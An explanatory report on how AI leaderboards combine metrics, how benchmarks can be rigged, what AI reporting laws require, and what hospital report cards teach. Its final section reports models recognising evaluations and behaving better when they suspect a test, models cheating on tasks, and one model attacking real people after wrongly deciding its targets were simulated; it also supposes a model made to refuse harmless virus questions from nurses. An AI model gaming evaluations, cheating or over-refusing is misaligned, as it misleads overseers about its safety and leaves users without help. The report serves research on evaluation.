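The measure combines public tests of factual knowledge, problem solving and social bias. Spangher and colleagues tried several ways of combining the tests and kept the one whose results agreed best with Arena. The correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the exam MMLU, though with only 14 models the difference may be partly luck. A company that uses such a measure to guide development will tend to favour what Arena's voters like, even if it never submits a model to Arena.

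Spangher and colleagues admit that "any attempt to aggregate many capabilities into a single number will create problems". In their results, GPT-4o led on factual knowledge, a Mistral model on social bias and Gemini Pro on problem solving. They also report speed separately, so each model gets two numbers.

Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky argued against ranking models by accuracy alone in their 2020 paper, *Utility Is in the Eye of the User*. They borrowed the economic idea of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks a slow, expensive model no lower than an equally accurate fast one, because slowness and expense affect only the people who run the model. It also doesn't reflect improvements too small to change a model's rank, although users benefit from them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted leaderboards to publish model size, energy use and speed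 so that users could judge for themselves.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Managers within one company can agree on what they need and choose weights to match. A public leaderboard has readers with different needs, and no single set of weights suits all of them.

### How the weights pick the winner

Publishing several metrics doesn't stop people from asking which model is best, and somebody then has to combine the metrics. Suppose that three models have these scores:

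| | Capability | Safety | Average with 50% on capability | With 60% | With 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 60 | 75.0 | 78.0 | **81.0** |
| Model Y | 80 | 78 | 79.0 | **79.2** | 79.4 |
| Model Z | 70 | 90 | **80.0** | 78.0 | 76.0 |

Each model comes first under one of the three weightings. Model Y comes first only if capability has between about 55% and 64% of the weight. The choice of weighting depends on how much harm from unsafe behaviour someone will accept in return for more capability, so better measurement can't settle which weighting is right.

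Even a small weight can matter, as when the 5% for hallucination decided whether OpenAI tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' index.

### Limits from voting theory

An organiser could try to avoid weights by treating each test as a voter who ranks the models. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every such method has a flaw. With three or more models, no rule for combining rankings can always meet all of these conditions:

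- It produces a complete overall ranking, whatever the rankings on the individual tests.
- If one model beats another on every test, it also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- No single test dictates the result.

When a leaderboard reports several metrics, majority rule can fail to pick a best model. Suppose three models rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on honesty; and C, A, B on security. A beats B on two of the three properties, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so majority rule gives no winner.

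Mean win rate always gives a ranking but breaks the third condition. Suppose A beats B on two tests out of three. Its win rate is 67%, and B's is 33%. The organiser then adds two weak models, C and D, which lose to B on every test but beat A on the third:

| | Order of the four models |
|---|---|
| Test 1 | A, B, C, D |
| Test 2 | A, B, C, D |
| Test 3 | B, C, D, A |

A's win rate is still 67%, but B's rises to 78%, so B takes first place although neither A nor B has changed. B's developer could cause this by entering the two weak models itself.

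Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average of scores, because the average uses the size of each lead as well as the order. But averaging works only if a point means the same thing on every test. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that differences in scale and difficulty may make such comparisons meaningless, and that most benchmarks aim for one complete ranking anyway. The alternative is a partial ranking, which puts one model above another only if it does at least as well on every test. It would leave models X, Y and Z unranked.

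Arrow's theorem also concerns every possible set of rankings, and the rankings that real tests produce may be easier to combine. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) works out when a benchmark can meet all the theorem's conditions except the one requiring the rule to work for any set of rankings. If the tests mostly agree, for example, majority rule is unlikely to produce a cycle in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

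Tests that mostly agree produce a more stable combined ranking, but they are the least useful ones to combine. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. They found that the more a benchmark's tests disagreed about the order of the models, the more its overall ranking moved after changes that shouldn't matter. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package for repeating the analysis, gives adding weak models as an example of such a change.

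This is a particular problem for anyone who wants to add safety or honesty to a capability ranking. A safety or honesty test is worth adding because it ranks models differently, but that difference makes the combined ranking less stable. By contrast, HELM's rankings for long texts and for general capabilities had a correlation of 0.90 in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Combining those two would give a fairly stable ranking with little new information.

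### How many tests a developer has to game

Ranking models on many tests should make cheating harder. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder by calculating the fewest tests each model's developer would have to train on for the model to rank first. They assumed that a developer can train on any test, and that doing so gives its model a perfect score on that test without changing its other scores.

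Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their simple average over ten tests, and one model trails the leader by 6 points. It needs 60 more points in total. If it scores 40% on one test, its developers can close the gap by training it on that test alone until it scores 100%.

The researchers used two sets of published results, one covering 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and the other covering 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how many tests the median model would have to train on.

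| How the leaderboard combines tests | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of tests, against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to game because a perfect score on one test can't make up for losing to most other models on the rest. Gordienko and colleagues point out that HELM gave up this protection when it switched to the average score in 2025. HELM had reasons to switch, since win rates depend on which other models are included and tiny score differences can change them.

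The median model is a poor guide to the danger, though, because models near the top have the most to gain from cheating and need the smallest improvement to finish first. On MMLU, three of the 22 models, including the current leader, could finish first under the average score by training on five subjects or fewer. Under mean win rate, only the current leader could. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could finish first by training on five tasks or fewer under the average score, 22 under mean win rate and 15 under majority rule. Majority rule therefore best protects the top of that ranking from cheating, although for a typical model it works no better than the median score.

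All of these tests measure capability. If an organiser added one honesty test to the 57 subjects, a developer could reach first place under any of the four rules without improving on that test. Even under mean win rate, the median model can reach first place without improving on about 12 subjects. Reporting many metrics therefore doesn't guarantee that each one affects who ranks first.

### Four formats

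An organiser who wants developers to care about a neglected property can report it in a table with no total score, include it in a weighted average, set a minimum standard for it, or subtract a penalty from the main score. The table applies each format to models X, Y and Z.

| Format | First place | Reward for making a model safer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and safety side by side, no total | Nobody | Only what readers of the safety column give |
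| Weighted average, 70% capability | Model X | Steady, but less than half the reward for capability |
| Safety of at least 75, then rank by capability | Model Y | Large just below 75, none above it |
| Capability minus one point for each point of safety short of 100 | Model Z | Steady, and equal to the reward for capability |

A table without a total score is the least misleading format, because it doesn't imply that one set of weights suits everyone. It also lets developers advertise the column where they do best. Someone still has to decide which column comes first, and NIST's face recognition leaderboard shows accuracy first.

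With a weighted average, developers always gain something from improving the property, but they can also offset a low score on it with gains elsewhere. Model X can make up for losing 7 points of safety by gaining 3 points of capability. Under Libra's formula, the more lopsided a model becomes, the larger the gain it needs to offset each further point lost.

A minimum standard stops developers from lowering one metric below a set level to raise another. They have no reason to improve the metric beyond that level, so many models may score just above it. A short test also lets some unsafe models pass by luck. Suppose a safety test has 100 questions and requires 75 correct answers. A model that would get 73% right in the long run has about a 37% chance of passing. If a developer submits five equally unsafe variants, each with independent luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%.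 With 1,000 questions and the same 75% minimum, the chance that at least one of the five passes falls to about 35%.

The penalty in the table gives the same ranking as an average with equal weights, since both rank the models by the sum of the two scores. A penalty is more useful when it applies to the same answers that earn the points, as on AA-Omniscience, because its size then determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

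Penalizing failures on other properties can produce odd rankings. Suppose a coding leaderboard gave a point for each working, secure feature and subtracted one for each working feature with a security hole. On the SusVibes tasks, with the SWE-agent framework, Claude 4 Sonnet would score 22 − 84 = −62 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 12 − 22 = −10. Gemini, the less capable agent, would rank higher, and an agent that wrote nothing would beat both with a score of 0. That ranking may be right for a bank's login page, but it would be a strange way to choose a programmer's assistant.

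### Whether developers respond

There is little evidence that leaderboards reporting many metrics by choice have changed what developers build. The published accounts of HELM and Libra-Leaderboard describe methods and results, but don't report that any developer improved a model in response. HELM might have had some unrecorded influence, but its designers removed calibration, robustness and fairness from its general ranking within about a year, which left developers little time to compete on them.

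Companies have adopted the model card format without adopting a common set of tests, and when Stanford HAI counted responsible-AI results, most were missing.

The evidence that a penalty inside the main score helps is better but still mixed. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience fell for Google's and OpenAI's models, though the decline may have had other causes, and the rate for Anthropic's best-known model did not fall. There is no comparable record for a minimum standard on a public AI leaderboard. The closest example is OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o episode, to block releases over deception.

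*Gender Shades* reported separate error rates with no total, and it drew the strongest response. Developers can therefore be moved to work on a property that is not in the headline score, but a column in the middle of a long leaderboard rarely attracts as much publicity as that study did.

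## Laws and proposals for mandatory reporting

A law can require every developer to publish its results, even bad ones. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on what developers of advanced AI models must report. As of December 2026, none of these laws requires a score on a specific test, so a buyer who read every required report still could not rank rival models by honesty or security.

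### What developers must report now

| Law | Applies from | Who reports | Who sees the results | Fixed, comparable metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the largest | Mainly regulators | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | Customers, through the instructions for use | Accuracy, but the provider picks the metric |
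| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | The public, with redactions | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | The public, with redactions | No |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results and the model's known or estimated energy use. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public gets only a summary of the training data, and developers have largely stopped including energy figures in release reports. Many open models are exempt.

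The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, which the Act doesn't name, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. They publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

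The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, come closest to a compulsory score. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give results for specific groups of people, as the face-analysis audits did. But one company could report the share of all applicants its system classifies correctly, and another the share of suitable applicants its system finds, and the two figures would not be comparable. Under the Act, the Commission only has to encourage common benchmarks. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover.

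California's law requires more public disclosure. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Each must publish a transparency report with every new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, as MultiState (2025) notes. In addition, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which may be none. Summaries of the risks from models a company uses internally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and not to the public.

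The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Ordinary sycophancy, poor calibration and insecure code will rarely meet that definition. Even if Grok 4.1 had come out after the law took effect, xAI would not have had to publish the model's sycophancy rate.

New York's law will add little for a buyer. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer can comply by putting the information in the kind of model card that large companies already publish (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). But New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make further rules (Davis Wright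 Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). The department might be able to use these powers to ask for results in a common format.

### Who wants more, and who objects

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2024 that AI developers voluntarily publish regular transparency reports in a standard format, an idea they took from social media companies. A compulsory version would name a set of tests and require every developer to publish its results with each release. That would fill the gaps in Stanford HAI's count of responsible-AI results, or at least show which developers had not reported theirs.

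In *The missing column*, the blogger fargento wants the main comparison table of every model launch to include an alignment score next to the coding scores. Alignment here means roughly that the model doesn't lie, cheat or act against the user's wishes. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 compared the model with OpenAI's and Google's on software tasks, but its alignment chart, further down, compared it only with other Anthropic models. fargento suggests averaging the results of existing tests for unwanted behaviour, linking to the breakdown, and letting people debate a better formula in public.

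The post also raises the possibility that the numbers look bad and no laboratory wants to publish first. That is the best argument for mandatory reporting, although fargento doesn't call for a law. If every developer had to publish on the same terms, no laboratory would be alone in reporting bad numbers.

Legislators have come closest to requiring independent checks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to have annual third-party audits from 2030, a delay meant to give an auditing industry time to grow. The auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocols, a weaker requirement than having outsiders test the model. California dropped the audits before passing the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped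 its audit requirement and lowered the fines.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had objected that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". A short list of named tests would partly answer that complaint. Federal opposition is harder to satisfy. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Whatever the order's other purposes, a single standard is a reasonable goal for reporting, because fifty states with fifty lists of tests would be expensive to obey and would produce fewer comparable results than one list.

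### What a compulsory list would have to fix

A law that only named the required tests would not make results comparable. An instruction to guess nearly quadrupled GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA, so a developer required only to publish its SimpleQA result could change that result substantially through its choice of prompt. The law would also need to specify the prompt, the version of the questions, the grader, and whether the company's usual safeguards are switched on. A single outside tester could apply the same settings to every developer's models, which is the main advantage of independent testing over self-reporting for comparability. An average alignment score would be the hardest result to interpret, because two models could get the same score even if one lost points for flattering users and the other for deleting their files.

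Testing costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If a full set of tests cost $500,000 per release, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $5 million. California's revenue threshold avoids this problem by exempting small companies, but their models may be just as sycophantic. A public testing body could spare small developers the expense, but it would need continued funding because tests become less useful over time and have to be replaced.

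Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this wear. They write a benchmark score as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*,

where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is a systematic bias, *ε* is random error and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. If validity halves, the random part of the score doubles in size. A question adds most to validity when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do, and it adds less the more developers know about it in advance. Validity therefore falls as models improve and as questions leak, and the organisers have to replace old questions with harder ones.

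Hard questions require rare experts. In the paper's data, people who worked on the most difficult quarter of tasks earned a premium over their usual pay that was about 28 percentage points higher than the premium for people who worked on the easiest quarter. The data come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts, and cover pay for difficult evaluation work, not the cost of a full benchmark. Still, they make it unlikely that a legislature could write a good list of benchmarks once and never update it. New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months later. A law that named SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI stopped recommending after eight months of rapid gains, could have been out of date before it took effect.

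A fixed, public list of questions would be the easiest to write into law, but it is also the easiest to train on. Keeping the questions secret helps a test stay useful for longer, but then outsiders can't check them. Esposito and Zhang's solution is to keep the live questions secret while the organisers publish how they choose experts, look for leaks and decide to retire a test. In their model, publishing questions lowers validity and publishing procedures raises it. Both results follow directly from the model's assumptions, so they aren't evidence, but the assumptions seem reasonable.

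### Influence over the list

A compulsory score is worth more to a company than an optional one, so the company has more reason to influence what the score measures. Esposito and Zhang add this to their model by letting a firm shift the weight of each question:

*ω* = *ω*₀ + *λℓa*.

Here *ω*₀ is the weight the question would have without the firm's influence, *ℓ* is the firm's effort to influence the designers, *λ* is how readily they give way, and *a* is whether the question favours the firm. The firm compares the reward from a higher score with the cost of the effort, so its incentive to interfere grows with that reward and with how readily the designers give way. If the cost rises with the square of the effort, for example, doubling the reward for each extra point doubles the effort.

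A firm can improve its ranking without openly changing any weights by lobbying over which tests get onto the list. Suppose a list has five equally weighted tests. Company A's model scores 90 on two of them and 60 on the other three, for an average of 72, and company B's model scores 75 on all five. If A persuades the designers to replace one of its weak tests with another on which its model scores 90 and B's scores 75, A's average rises to 78 and it overtakes B. Neither model has changed, and A can defend the new test as a good one.

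Esposito and Zhang have no data on how often this happens. At least one such dispute has arisen, over the EU's code of practice. The Commission held separate workshops for model developers while experts were drafting the code, and in 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained that large companies had privileged access. Developers know things about testing that a regulator needs to hear, so excluding them would probably make the list worse. It would be safer to let them comment in public and leave the choice to people whose pay doesn't depend on the developers.

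Independent testing has a similar weakness if developers choose and pay the tester, since a tester that wants more work has a reason to please them. Government bodies such as the American CAISI avoid that conflict but can have political motives.

Any list will omit some properties, and effort diversion could make those properties worse. Current laws already carry this risk because they concentrate on catastrophes. That focus is defensible, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is worse than one that agrees too readily with users. But a company with a limited testing budget will spend it on what the law requires, and may have less left to test for sycophancy or the security of ordinary code. Reserving a few places on the list for tests that the organisers announce only afterwards would make it riskier for companies to neglect everything else.

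### Hospital report cards

Heart surgery is an unusually good test of the effects of mandatory reporting. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital wouldn't look bad just for taking difficult cases.

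The adjustment could use only what was in the records, and a surgeon who examines a patient knows more. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two further reasons why a surgeon might avoid very ill patients even if the adjustment were right on average. First, weak hospitals look most like strong ones when they treat healthier patients, who do almost as well anywhere. Second, outcomes for very ill patients are less predictable, so a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's published record.

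The published figure can then mislead, as in this invented example. Suppose the operation cuts the risk of death from 20% to 10% for 1,000 severely ill patients and from 3% to 2% for 1,000 healthier ones. Surgeons have time for only 1,000 operations, and the records don't distinguish the two groups.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on severely ill patients | 500 | 200 |
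| Operations on healthier patients | 500 | 800 |
| Deaths among patients who had the operation | 60 (6.0%) | 36 (3.6%) |
| Deaths among everyone else | 115 | 166 |
| All deaths | 175 | 202 |

The published death rate falls by 40%, and 27 more people die.

To find out what happened in practice, Dranove and colleagues studied elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. They included patients who didn't have the operation, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. They then compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states over the same years.

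Surgeons in the two states did more bypass operations after publication, but on healthier patients. Severely ill patients had fewer bypasses, and according to a summary by the University of Bristol, hospitals gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't count. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

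Publication also seems to have helped match patients to hospitals. Each hospital's patients became more alike in how ill they were, which suggests that more of the sickest were going to the hospitals best able to treat them. Other studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements, but they mainly covered patients who had the operation, so they would have missed anyone the surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. This finding is based on two states over a few years, and it assumes that nothing else specific to those states changed heart care at the same time. Hospitals may also have improved later, when they had no easy ways left to make their results look better.

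An AI company can also choose its cases. If it had to publish an average error rate across all the languages it supports, it could improve the figure by dropping the languages in which its model does worst. If it had to publish how often its model answers dangerous questions about biology, it could lower that rate by making the model refuse nearly every question about viruses, including those from nurses. The nurses and the speakers of the dropped languages would then go without help, like the patients nobody would operate on. A reporting rule modelled on the study's method would count everyone who asked for help and require companies to publish refusals of harmless requests and withdrawn services alongside failures.

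### When the model knows it is a test

Surgeons changed their behaviour because they knew what the state was counting. A language model can similarly change its behaviour within a single test if it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

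A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on the suspicion, but the suspicion makes a good score much harder to interpret. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases, and its published misbehavior rate across all the cases is 2%. If the suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, it also misbehaves in about 2% of the cases where it doesn't suspect a test. If it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, all the failures come from the other 4% of cases, and its failure rate there is 2/4, or 50%.

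Suspecting a test seems to change some models' behaviour more than others'. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a chance to cheat on a task, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The gap between the models was therefore 23 points without the line and 46 points with it, so a ranking based on recognisable tests would have put them in the right order but doubled the difference. The result comes from one situation and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

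In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices got better or worse, or by how much.

The properties a leaderboard score leaves out can get worse when models compete on that score. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The right purpose and a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions. The gap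 was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. An alignment score can therefore understate or overstate how well a model behaves, and a reader can't correct for the error without knowing its direction.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the researchers recreated the situation and found that the model often decided its targets were simulated, for reasons that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

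If a law required every launch table to include an alignment score, the score would measure how a model behaves in situations it often suspects are tests. A high failure rate would give buyers good reason to worry, but a low one would be only weak reassurance, and a small difference between two low rates might reflect how readily each model spots a test. fargento concedes that a gamed alignment score is worse than a gamed coding score, because it makes an unsafe model look safe, but argues that the alternative is a private figure nobody can check. That is a good reason to publish the score but a poor reason to rank models by it.

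Keeping questions secret would help less against a model recognising that it is being tested than against memorised answers, because a model can recognise the kind of situation without having seen the wording. A more useful rule would require developers to report, alongside the score, how often the model identified a possible test and how its behaviour compared with similar cases in real use. Hsu and Arnesen write that they are starting to track the second figure directly. Only the developer holds the records of real use, so outsiders could check that figure only if the law gave an independent tester access to those records, with protection for users' privacy.
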